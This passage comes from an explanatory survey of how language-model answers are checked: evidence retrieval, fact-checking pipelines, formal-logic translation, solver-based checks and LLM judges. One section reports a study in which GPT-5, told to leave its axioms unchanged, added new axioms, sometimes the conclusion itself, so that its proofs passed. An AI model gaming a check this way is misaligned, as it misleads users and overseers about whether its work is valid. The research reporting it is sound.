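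On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by about 8 percentage points on average, compared with about 9 for VeriScore. Liu and colleagues also had two models judge the claims that each method extracted from 200 longer answers. The answers supported 98% to 99% of TriQua's claims and 96% to 97% of VeriScore's. More of VeriScore's claims could be understood on their own (97% to 98%, against 94% to 95% for TriQua), but some contained information that was not in the answer.

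Judging short claims whole worked slightly better than splitting them. When given the relevant evidence, Qwen3.5-397B had an F1 of 86.2% judging each claim whole and 85.9% splitting it with TriQua. A smaller version scored 87.6% and 83.5%. TriQua was often too strict because it rejected a claim if any part of it failed. But the test supplied the evidence, so it didn't measure what may be the main advantage of splitting, which is that narrower claims are easier to search for.

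Splitting claims hurts accuracy more when every claim is forced into the same form. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) had small models look separately for evidence of who, what, when, where, why and how. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on FEVER, a set of claims based on Wikipedia, fell from 88.7% to 61.1%. It recovered to 78.7% when the model compared the evidence with the full claim before giving a verdict. Splitting each claim into however many facts it naturally contained gave 93.3%, better than not splitting. So it is probably safest to split only as far as the search requires, and to give the verifier the original sentence as well as the extracted claim.

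### Searching for evidence

The simplest search ranks passages by the words they share with the claim. *Dense* search compares lists of numbers that represent meaning, so it can match "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction". *Hybrid* search combines the two rankings.

A verifier can misjudge a claim if it sees only a small part of the right page. SAFE makes five searches for each claim but uses only the snippets that Google returns. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) explain in *HalluHard* that a true claim can fail because the evidence is in a table or footnote, and a false one can pass because a snippet is ambiguous. Their verifier opens web pages and PDFs and searches again if a model judges the evidence insufficient. On about 120 claims from answers to research questions, it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time about whether the source supported the claim, compared with 82%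 for SAFE, a difference of only about seven claims. The two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

Fan and colleagues then tested models in conversations about law, research, medicine and programming, with instructions to cite sources. Web search lowered Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate from 60% to 30% and that of GPT-5.2 with reasoning from 54% to 38%. Newer models have since replaced both. The results for research questions show what search fixed and what it didn't:

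| Share of claims (%) | Source missing or wrong | Source does not support the content |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39 | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6 | 52 |

With search, the models mostly cited real sources, but they still credited those sources with claims that weren't in them. One answer cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, for the claim that the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists, but its criteria exclude questions whose answers change over time.

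### Evidence that matches a claim without supporting it

Like the model that wrote the answer, a verifier can mistakenly accept a passage just because it is about the right subject. Dey and Collomosse use the term "warrant gap" for the difference between a correct verdict and one that the cited evidence justifies. In one of their examples, the verdict "supported" was correct, but the cited passage was about a different date.

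They sort these failures into several types, most of which could occur with the ibuprofen answer. A passage about stomach bleeding in people who take ibuprofen covers the right drug and organ but doesn't support a comparison with aspirin. In a "patchwork", each passage matches part of the claim but none supports the whole. For example, one passage might give UK limits for a different painkiller and another might mention 1,200 mg of ibuprofen in the United States. An "undercutter" is context that defeats a claim the passage seems to support, such as the four-hour wait missing from the ibuprofen answer.

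Dey and Collomosse measured the gap by using a separate model to test whether the passage cited for each "supported" verdict entails the claim. When Gemma 2 9B judged FEVER claims directly, 88.7% of its verdicts were correct, but only 49.7% of its "supported" verdicts passed this test. These figures overstate the gap because the test is strict. Across three models that judged claims directly, only 59% of the "supported" verdicts that agreed with human labels passed, as did 8% of those that conflicted with the labels.

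Comparing the evidence with the full claim usually raised the pass rate. It does not solve the problem of undercutters, because the search may not have returned the missing context.

### What an answer leaves out

To catch an omission, a checker needs a statement of what a complete answer contains. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) provides one for each of 1,813 questions about everyday photographs, such as what a dish is and how to cook it. A language model drafted these statements from web sources, and people revised them. Software then converted each statement into pass-or-fail checks. If several answers are acceptable, a check might require at least two dishes from a list of seven. For a process, each step has its own check, and another check covers the order.

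A judge marks each check as met, partly met, missing or contradicted. If M, P, S and C are the numbers of checks with each mark, the score is

s = (M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

Suppose an answer meets six of ten checks, partly meets two and omits the other two. Its score is 7/10, or 0.70. If it contradicts the last two instead of omitting them, its score falls to 3/12, or 0.25, so a wrong guess lowers the score more than an omission does. The full score is a weighted average of the scores for essential content (60%), useful content (30%) and background (10%).

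The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%. It had also drafted the questions and the required content, which may have helped it even though people revised the drafts. The method works better for a benchmark, where people can prepare the checks in advance, than for everyday questions like the one about ibuprofen.

### Finding the evidence and using it

When a fact-checker gives a wrong verdict, it may have missed the evidence or failed to use it. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes by following the evidence human annotators chose for each claim through every stage. Of the 293 claims, 100 came from FEVER, 93 from its deliberately harder successor FEVER 2.0, and 100 from AVeriTeC, which contains real-world claims. The judge, Qwen 3.5 9B, read up to eight passages and answered "supported", "refuted", "not enough information"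 or "conflicting evidence".

They first searched small collections that contained only the annotators' evidence, with 46 passages for FEVER and 52 for FEVER 2.0. They then searched full collections of 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia and, for AVeriTeC, 55 million from archived web pages. Five "controllers" decided what to search for:

- *Single pass* searches once, with the claim as the query.
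- The *adaptive gate* has the model decide whether the passages are sufficient and, if not, searches for the missing fact.
- The *question ledger* has the model write up to three questions, searches for each, and follows up on any that remain open.
- The *dependency controller* uses each answer in the next query. To check whether the founder of Acme was born in France, it first finds the founder's name and then searches for that person's birthplace.
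- The *tool agent* lets the model choose its own searches and the passages to read.

The table gives accuracy with hybrid search, first for the small collections and then for the full ones. The agent chose its own type of search.

| Accuracy (%), small → full | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 81 → 62 | 74 → 57 | 65 → 36 | About 1 |
| Adaptive gate | 81 → 65 | 69 → 56 | 65 → 34 | 2 to 3 |
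| Question ledger | 81 → 63 | 70 → 57 | 64 → 37 | 4 to 5 |
| Dependency controller (small only) | 67 | 52 | 45 | 8 to 10 |
| Tool agent | 80 → 66 | 67 → 52 | 65 → 42 | 4 to 11 |

With the small collections, the single-pass method gave the judge all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, so further searches could add almost nothing. The dependency controller did worst, partly because it often failed to produce a valid plan or intermediate answer.

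Even so, single pass returned "not enough information" for 34 claims whose correct verdict was "supported" or "refuted". The judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases, the judge itself returned "not enough information". For example, it did not infer that a science-fiction film was not a horror film, or divide two numbers to check a percentage. In the other 18, the judge returned "supported" or "refuted", but validation rules changed the verdict to "not enough information".

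One of these rules allows a "supported" verdict only if the judge marked at least one passage as supporting the claim. One FEVER claim stated that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. The judge reasoned that the claim was false and marked the sentence as refuting it, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage was marked as supporting, the rule changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong, and discarded the judge's reasoning, which pointed to the right verdict. Taking the verdict from the judge's marks on the passages would have corrected all five cases of this kind.

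In ten of the 18 cases, a rule overturned a correct verdict from the judge. Seven of the ten came from a rule that requires evidence of who said what whenever a claim contains a reporting word. The noun "states" triggered this rule in a claim that 35% of revenue in Nigeria goes to states. Across all 293 claims, the rules changed 24 verdicts, ten for the worse and five for the better. On AVeriTeC, they lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%, just below the 66% a program would get by always answering "refuted". Pavlíček and colleagues still see a use for such rules, because a verdict that nobody can trace to a passage doesn't help a reader much. They recommend recording each verdict before and after validation so that designers can see which errors the rules introduce.

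Pavlíček and colleagues also gave identical passages to ten judges with 9 to 122 billion parameters. Each judge returned "not enough information" for 17 to 82 of the 215 claims that should have been "supported" or "refuted". Larger models did not reliably do better. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model had the lowest count, 17, while its 27- and 122-billion-parameter relatives had 37 and 28. The rules accounted for 85 of the 476 total abstentions, and the judges themselves for the rest. Some abstentions may have been justified, because the researchers did not confirm in this experiment that the passages were sufficient. The strongest current models might also do better than these ten.

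With the full collections, single-pass accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and no controller recovered more than a few of those points. Rerunning single pass with almost identical judge input changed its accuracy by two to five points, so most of the differences between controllers are too small to interpret. In a later, more stable run, the adaptive gate gained one to four points. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, the tool agent was right 54.2% of the time and single pass 55.7%, although the agent made nearly nine times as many model calls.

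Almost all of the loss on the Wikipedia claims came from those whose correct verdict was "not enough information". Single pass got 49 of these 65 claims right with the small collections but only 14 with the full one. The small collections often had nothing on the subject, which made abstaining easy. The full one had related pages, and the judge usually treated them as settling the claim. This looks like the warrant gap, though Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether some of these verdicts were justified. On AVeriTeC, the problem was more often the search. Only 39 of 99 claims had every page the annotators cited in the collections, and single pass delivered passages from all the cited pages for only six.

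### What documents cannot settle

Even a perfect search returns only what people have written, and some of that is wrong, like the leaflet about the Golden Gate Bridge. Ten websites that copied the leaflet would not be ten independent sources. Sometimes the most useful evidence is about where a claim came from. In four of the AVeriTeC cases where the judge abstained, the passages traced a story to a satirical or fabricated news site. The annotators took this as a refutation, but the judge did not, because the passages contained nothing about the event itself.

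Conflicting sources are difficult even when each is reliable, and some conflicts are harder to explain than the two dates for the ibuprofen patent. With the full collections, single pass was right about only one of the six AVeriTeC claims that annotators had labelled as having conflicting evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues also report that no system in a recent AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence.

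A saved copy of Wikipedia cannot confirm anything that happened after it was saved, and it may contradict a claim that has since become true, such as one about a new limit on a drug. Live web search helps, though early reports of recent events may be few and may need correction later.

Many true claims don't appear in any document. A system whose only verdicts are "supported" and "not supported", like the one Magomere and colleagues tested, treats these claims like false ones, which amounts to the closed-world assumption. Obscure subjects are a particular risk because the model is also more likely to guess about them. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained more often when asked about invented artworks and research papers than about real but little-known ones. They suggest that a model has usually seen some trace of a real subject, which gives a guess some chance of being right.

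If a search finds nothing, a designer can have the system abstain or let it rely on the model's memory. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark updated in October 2026, tests how well models recall facts and whether they abstain when they can't. Its score rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and ignores abstentions. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 67, and answered 79% of the questions correctly. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answered about 12% wrong and abstained on about 9%, so it guessed more often than it abstained on questions it could not answer correctly.

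The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. Two versions of Gemini 4 had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. A low rate does not mean that a model knows much, since a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero.

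## Translating answers into formal logic

A model that compares a claim with a passage can misjudge the claim even when the passage settles it. Formal logic would replace that judgment with a calculation. Once the rules and the answer are both formulas, a solver such as Z3 can run two tests:

1. Can the rules and the answer all be true together? If not, the answer contradicts the rules.
2. Can the rules be true and the answer false? If not, the answer follows from the rules.

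If the rules allow both the answer and its negation, they leave the question open. If the rules contradict each other, they allow neither, and every answer both follows from them and contradicts them, so a designer has to exclude this case first. For the kinds of formula that a solver can handle, its verdict covers every possible case. But the formulas have to be written first. When a model translates ordinary language into formal logic, this is called *autoformalization*, and a mistake in the translation can make a valid proof useless.

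### One rule, three verdicts

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a checking service that works this way. The example in AWS's *Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks* is an airline that requires passengers to email any correction to the spelling of a name within 24 hours of buying the ticket. A translation of this rule needs three variables: *accepted* (the airline accepts the correction), *email* (the passenger sends it by email) and *hours* (the time since the purchase). The rule could then read:

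accepted ↔ (email ∧ hours ≤ 24)

Suppose a passenger reserved a seat at 9 a.m. on Monday and paid for it at 9 a.m. on Tuesday. At 9 p.m. on Tuesday, she asks the airline's chatbot whether she can still email a correction, and the chatbot answers that the airline will accept it. In the translation, *email* is true, and the chatbot's claim is that *accepted* is true. The value of *hours* depends on whether "buying" means reserving the seat or paying for it.

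| Translation of the rule | When she bought the ticket | Hours | Verdict on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| accepted ↔ (email ∧ hours ≤ 24) | When she reserved it | 36 | Contradicts the rule |
| accepted ↔ (email ∧ hours ≤ 24) | When she paid | 12 | Follows from the rule |
| accepted → (email ∧ hours ≤ 24) | When she paid | 12 | Left open |

The translation in the last row is more cautious. It treats an email within 24 hours as necessary but allows for other conditions, such as the type of ticket. The solver makes no mistake in any row. All three translations are reasonable, and only the airline knows which one it intended.

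### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes the service from the customer's side:

1. The customer uploads a document, such as a ticket policy. Language models extract a list of variables, each with a name, a type and a description, and a set of rules that connect them.
2. The customer reviews the rules in ordinary language. A report links each rule to the passage it came from and scores how completely and accurately the rules represent the document.
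3. The customer tests the policy. Generated scenarios test the rules themselves, while sample questions and answers test the translation.
4. In use, language models translate each question and answer into values for the variables, and the software tests those values against the rules.
5. The service returns its findings but doesn't block anything. The customer's own software decides whether to show the answer, have the model rewrite it or ask the user to clarify.

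In AWS's demonstration, a passenger receives a model's answer that the airline allows name changes at any time, even in person at the airport. The check marks the answer "Invalid" and shows the rule it breaks. It also shows that the answer would be valid if the passenger were told to submit the correction by email. A "Valid" result includes the assumptions it depends on, such as that the ticket type allows changes.

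Two other results give no verdict on the answer. TOO_COMPLEX can occur when, for example, a policy has too many variables or involves exponents. TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS is for text without one clear translation, and it would be the best result in the case of the passenger who paid a day after reserving. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes a tool, added in June 2026, that rewrites variable descriptions to reduce ambiguous results. Changing "time since purchase" to "time since payment" would remove the ambiguity in the passenger's case, but the translation would be wrong if the airline counts from the reservation. A drop in ambiguous results therefore doesn't by itself show that the translations have improved.

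The translation depends heavily on how the variables are described. If a variable for full-time work is described only as "works more than 20 hours per week", the service may not connect it with a user who writes "I'm a full-time employee". The service also checks only what the variables can express. AWS gives the example of a student who writes that he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the result may be "Valid".

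In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses." This is a best-case figure, and it doesn't measure the share of false statements that the service catches. The announcement doesn't describe the test or define accuracy. The 99% could be the share of correct answers that the service recognizes, in which case it might also pass many wrong ones. It could also be the share of "Valid" results that are correct, in which case the service might return no verdict on most answers. Either way, the remaining 1% probably comes from translation, because a sound solver makes no mistakes about the formulas it receives.

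### Why one sentence has several formulas

Some of these difficulties would remain even with a perfect translator. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) points out that a formula has no meaning until someone states what its symbols stand for. The names in Cube(A) ∧ Tet(B) ∧ LeftOf(A, B) suggest a cube to the left of a tetrahedron, but a solver would treat the formula exactly like P(A) ∧ Q(B) ∧ R(A, B).

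The choice of symbols also limits what a solver can infer. Brunello and colleagues translate "Every student passed some exam" in three ways. The first relates students to exams, the second gives each student the single property of having passed some exam, and the third adds grades. All three are defensible, but the second can't represent which exam a student passed, and only the third can be combined with a rule about grades. A verifier that compares a formula with a single reference will therefore reject some good translations.

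In practice, the vocabulary often lacks a term needed to translate the text. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to translating driving law into a logic for sequences of events. Its evaluation removed 48% of the data in existing benchmarks because of ambiguities and inconsistencies, which suggests that many published accuracy figures for translation are unreliable.

Repeating the translation can expose some of the ambiguity. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) has a model formalize each medical-device requirement several times, then tests whether the formulas agree. Like other checks that compare repeated answers, this can miss a misreading the model makes every time.

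### Translating there and back

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested translations without needing a correct formula for comparison. Their method is *round-trip verification*:

1. A model translates a legal rule into a formula.
2. It translates the formula back into English without seeing the original rule.
3. It translates this new English version into a second formula.
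4. Z3 searches for a case in which one formula is true and the other false. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent.

If the formulas differ, a model identifies the first step that went wrong, and the software repairs that step and redoes the later ones, up to three times. The researchers tested this on 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas statutes, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Before repair, 45% to 67% of the rules produced equivalent formulas, depending on the model and the set of rules. Repair raised this to between 79% and 86%.

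GPT-5.2 diagnosed its own mistakes poorly. It attributed the error to the first step in 83% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 97% for the other rules, mainly because the prompt instructed it to examine that step first. When Claude made the diagnoses and GPT-5.2 did everything else, 91% of the traffic rules and 95% of the others ended with equivalent formulas.

Equivalent formulas can still both be wrong. If the first translation omits a condition, the English version will omit it too, and the second formula will match the first. Amrollahi and colleagues estimated how often the meaning had changed by using a small natural language inference model to compare each original rule with its English back-translation. They counted a rule as drifted if the two contradicted each other or seemed unrelated. The counts below are calculated from their percentages and combine both models and both sets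 of rules.

| | Drifted | Did not drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas equivalent | 57 | 321 | 378 |
| Formulas not equivalent | 23 | 52 | 75 |

Drift was about twice as common when the formulas differed (31%) as when they were equivalent (15%), so the check is informative. But 57 of the 80 translations that had drifted passed it. The true number is uncertain because the small model is unreliable on legal wording. Still, round-trip verification seems more useful for choosing which translations a person should review first than for approving them.

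No repair method fixed 26 of the rules within three attempts. The difficulties included missing vocabulary, nested combinations of "and" and "or", limits that depend on another quantity, and exceptions. For example, a clause that suspends a duty could be translated back into English as a positive statement, which the next translation turned into the opposite of the original.

### Checking a formula against English grammar

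Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, avoid the problem of repeated mistakes by deriving the comparison formulas without a language model. Their software analyses the sentence with a large hand-written grammar of English, and a fixed set of conversion rules turns each possible reading into a formula. Z3 then compares the model's formula with each of them. "Every student read a book" has one reading in which the students may have read different books and another in which they all read the same one. A formula that matches either reading is acceptable. FOL-Proof returns one of four verdicts:

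- *Certified* means that the formula is equivalent to at least one reading.
- *NotDerivable* means that the search was complete and no reading it could convert was equivalent.
- *Abstain* means that the search was incomplete, the software couldn't convert the sentence, or the solver reached no result in time.
- *InvalidCandidate* means that the model's output is not a proper formula.

Clark and Katz built a test of 2,000 long sentences, each paired with a formula. Half of the formulas contained one deliberate error, such as a missing negation. FOL-Proof classified all 2,000 correctly. The best language model they used as a judge was right 74% of the time and accepted half of the wrong formulas. These judges had about 7 billion parameters or fewer, so a current leading model would probably do much better.

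On 3,000 translations that small models wrote, FOL-Proof agreed with the reference 99.7% of the time and made ten false accepts. Five came from sentences with two legitimate readings. The other five came from a reading that the grammar allows but speakers rarely intend. For example, "some birds do not fly" can pass as "no bird flies". Whether an answer is right depends on how readers will interpret it, which a grammar can't determine.

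These results come from simple, mostly artificial English. Each benchmark needed its own conversion rules, and the software has no general way to recognize synonyms, so it would have to abstain on much of what people and models ordinarily write.

### Valid proofs from wrong premises

Round-trip verification and FOL-Proof examine only the translation. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) studied what happens when the same model also has to prove something with its translation. The model might distort the premises until a proof succeeds, much as models learn to exploit a weak reward. The study gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, both since replaced by newer models, 303 problems about whether a conclusion follows from premises in English. The models wrote their proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks every step.

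When the models translated and proved in a single pass, 87% to 99% of their outputs passed Lean's checks, and the researchers found no systematic distortion. The models usually reported failure when they couldn't find a proof, even after a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

Kim and colleagues then separated the two stages. The models first wrote the premises as axioms, then looked for a proof, which they were supposed to do without changing the axioms. In 107 of 909 runs, GPT-5 added new axioms anyway. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers classified, it added the conclusion itself as an axiom, so the proof established nothing. Software can easily catch added axioms by comparing the list before and after the proof search.

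DeepSeek-R1 almost never added axioms. Its errors came earlier, in the translation, where this comparison can't detect them. In one single-pass problem, a question about "a design by Max" became one about a design that Max adores. Lean accepted the proof, and a language model acting as judge missed the change.

An error can also enter after the proof, when a model turns the solver's verdict into prose. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, showed that misleading text in the input could make a model give the user the opposite conclusion even while repeating the correct verdict. The solver's certificate covers only the verdict, not the sentence the user reads. If there are only a few possible verdicts, ordinary software can prevent this error by computing the conclusion from the verdict and displaying it without a model's explanation.

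### Proofs about software and mathematics

Formal proof works much better on computer programs, which already have an exact meaning. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries, the kind of work that used to take experts years.

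The specifications came from existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The proofs cover every input of up to 64 megabytes and total about 180 million lines for the proof checker Rocq, as reported in OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). While writing the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzz testing had missed.

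According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 places where the tests call the libraries, and they guarantee that the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They don't guarantee correct output, so an image library that turned every picture into a blank one could meet the same specification. The proofs also assume a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, so they apply to a real machine only as far as it behaves like the model.

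RISC-V is much less common than x86, the family of processors in most servers and many personal computers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a similar proof for a complete x86 program running on Linux. Both projects work with the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler to have translated the source code correctly.

Mathematics has the same advantage. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Claude wrote it in 11 days, largely on its own, in 13 million lines of Lean. Readers can trust the result without reading all those lines, but they have to confirm that the formal statement at the end matches the theorem. The theorem takes only one line to state: no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than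 2.

In each case, the specification was short or somebody had already written it. All 123 libraries had essentially the same specification, that the code does not crash. Claude could prove something stronger about zlib, the compression code in the Linux kernel, because a published standard, RFC 1950, defines the format exactly. Most software has no such standard. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes writing the specification and choosing the right assumptions.

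Even experts get specifications wrong. The developers of HACL*, a verified library of cryptographic code, have twice found errors in the specifications they were proving it against, according to Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark that tests whether models can write programs together with proofs. They judged the reference specification arguably wrong in 80 of the benchmark's 161 problems, although its creators had accepted every specification.

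Company policies and eligibility rules fall between software and ordinary conversation because they are written down, but in sentences that somebody still has to translate into formal logic. Most of what people ask a model about has no written rules, and no simple requirement applies to all good advice the way not crashing applies to software.

### Certainty and coverage

*Position* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026) argues that systems should rely on a symbolic verifier when people can state the constraints exactly, checking a solution takes much less work than finding one, and breaking a constraint has serious consequences. Its main example is Sudoku. SATNet, a neural network trained on these puzzles, solved 98.3% of those with 31 to 42 digits filled in at the start, but only 3.2% of those with 17 to 34. A stronger network, AKOrN, solved 89.5% of the harder puzzles by making 4,096 attempts at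 each. NeurASP uses a network only to read the digits and leaves the puzzle to a solver, so it never breaks a rule, though it can misread a digit.

Even if a neural network solved 99.9% of Sudoku grids correctly, finding the wrong ones would still require checking each grid's rows, columns and boxes. This argument for checking is convincing where the three conditions hold, but the first condition excludes most open-ended language. Kong and colleagues accept that certified methods are rigid about their inputs.

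A verifier is arguably of little use if it can rarely decide whether a translation is correct. Clark and Katz's results can be used to measure this drawback. They had a program answer reasoning questions using models' translations, under two policies. Under the strict policy, the program answered a question only if FOL-Proof had certified every sentence in it. Under the other, it preferred certified translations but fell back on unchecked ones. The program gave no wrong answers under the strict policy. The last column is calculated from the accuracy that Clark and Katz report for answered questions.

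| Share of all questions (%) | Right, strict policy | Right, with fallback | Wrong, with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 25.5 | 79.0 | 10.8 |
| RuleTaker | 70.2 | 92.8 | 3.8 |
| PrOntoQA | 56.7 | 87.4 | About 0 |

On ProofWriter, the fallback adds 53.5 right answers and about 11 wrong ones per 100 questions. The strict policy is therefore better only if a wrong answer does at least five times as much harm as a right one does good. On RuleTaker, the figure is about six. A hospital might well give up five or six right answers to avoid one wrong drug dose, but few people would make that trade with an ordinary chatbot.

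As a compromise, *Prove What You Can* (2026) proposes checking each step of a model's reasoning separately. The method translates each step and its supporting statements into formal logic, then uses a theorem prover to check whether the step follows. It keeps the steps that pass and omits the others without counting them against the answer. This is sensible, because a sound step can fail just because the model translated it badly. The method then labels the whole answer "fully", "partially" or "not" validated, and the paper finds that this label is a useful predictor of whether the answer is reliable.

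## Using other models as judges and training against their verdicts

Software can't reliably translate most ordinary answers into logic, and people can't read everything a model writes, so developers often have a second language model judge the first one's output. This is an external check, but the judge has usually learned from much of the same text and may have learned the same mistakes.

A judge's prompt can include a reference answer, which is known to be right, along with the question and the answer to check. The judge then only has to check whether the two answers agree. Without a reference, it has to rely on what it learned in training. Suppose a judge has learned that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1936. If the prompt gives 1937 as the reference, the judge can still reject 1936 by comparing the two. Without the reference, it will probably accept 1936 and reject 1937.

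Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this effect by using one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed. A judge without a reference answer is therefore least useful for checking a model more accurate than itself.

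### Breaking a task into criteria

A *rubric* is a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. For the question about ibuprofen and back pain, it might require the answer to:

- give the UK limit without a prescription as 1,200 mg a day;
- tell the reader to wait at least four hours between doses;
- warn against taking ibuprofen with aspirin;
- name the main conditions that make ibuprofen unsuitable.

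The judge reads the question, the answer and one criterion, then returns "yes" or "no" with a short justification. Software combines the verdicts into a score, often giving some criteria more weight. The ibuprofen answer meets only the first criterion. The judge needs no medical knowledge to find this out, because the rubric's author supplied it. But a rubric is a specification like any other, so the judge will miss any fault the author didn't think of.

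Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested this kind of judging on the work of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. They collected 2,458 pairs, each consisting of an output and a criterion, and two groups of people labelled each pair independently. The outputs were research reports averaging about 7,000 tokens and complete records of coding tasks averaging about 49,000. The table gives *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of met criteria that a judge accepts and the share of unmet criteria it rejects.

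| Balanced accuracy (%) | Research reports | Coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |

All three models have since been replaced by newer ones, but the best of them were already about as accurate as the annotators. This result covers only clear criteria, because the researchers removed those that people couldn't label consistently, about 6% of the total.

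Peng and colleagues read through the judges' mistakes and found two main kinds. In *partial satisfaction*, the judge falsely accepts an answer that meets only part of the criterion. It might accept "space out your doses" where the rubric requires a wait of four hours. In *requirement expansion*, the judge falsely rejects an answer for failing a condition that isn't in the rubric. It might reject a correct daily limit because the answer doesn't cite the NHS.

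The judges tended to make different mistakes. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding tasks and often treated optional steps as required, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was more lenient and Claude was the strict one. The three judges' errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding tasks.

Results also depend on how developers run the judge. Judging four or five criteria in one prompt takes less computation, but it lowered every tested model's score on coding tasks, often by more than ten points. Asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote helped, but nearly all the gain came from the first three to five votes.

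### Why independent errors matter

The low overlap seems to suggest using several different judges and taking a majority vote. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges each give the wrong yes-or-no verdict on 10% of outputs. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. If they all err on the same outputs, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the second and third judges add nothing. For a case in between, suppose all three share a single verdict on 40% of outputs and err independently on the rest. Any two judges' errors then have a correlation of 0.4.

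| Correlation between errors | Majority wrong | All three agree | Wrong when all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2.8% | 73% | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 5.7% | 84% | 4.8% |
| 1 (identical) | 10% | 100% | 10% |

The last column shows how often a unanimous verdict is wrong, which matters most to anyone who treats unanimity as proof. The rate rises from about one in 700 with independent judges to about one in 21 with a correlation of 0.4.

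A correlation of 0.4 is realistic. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right label for each of the 1,000 items was the most common choice among 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of effective votes, where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation:

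n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so no number of similar judges would match three independent ones. A majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% if the nine had erred independently. The judges were unanimous on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. On two other sets of sentences, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, though a designer would need labelled examples to know which judge was best.

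Choosing judges from different companies helped little. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies. Having the judges reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation. Some of the correlation comes from the items, many of which were chosen because people disagree about them. By the same measure, ten people would supply only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. But the judges supplied only 2.7 effective votes even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed.

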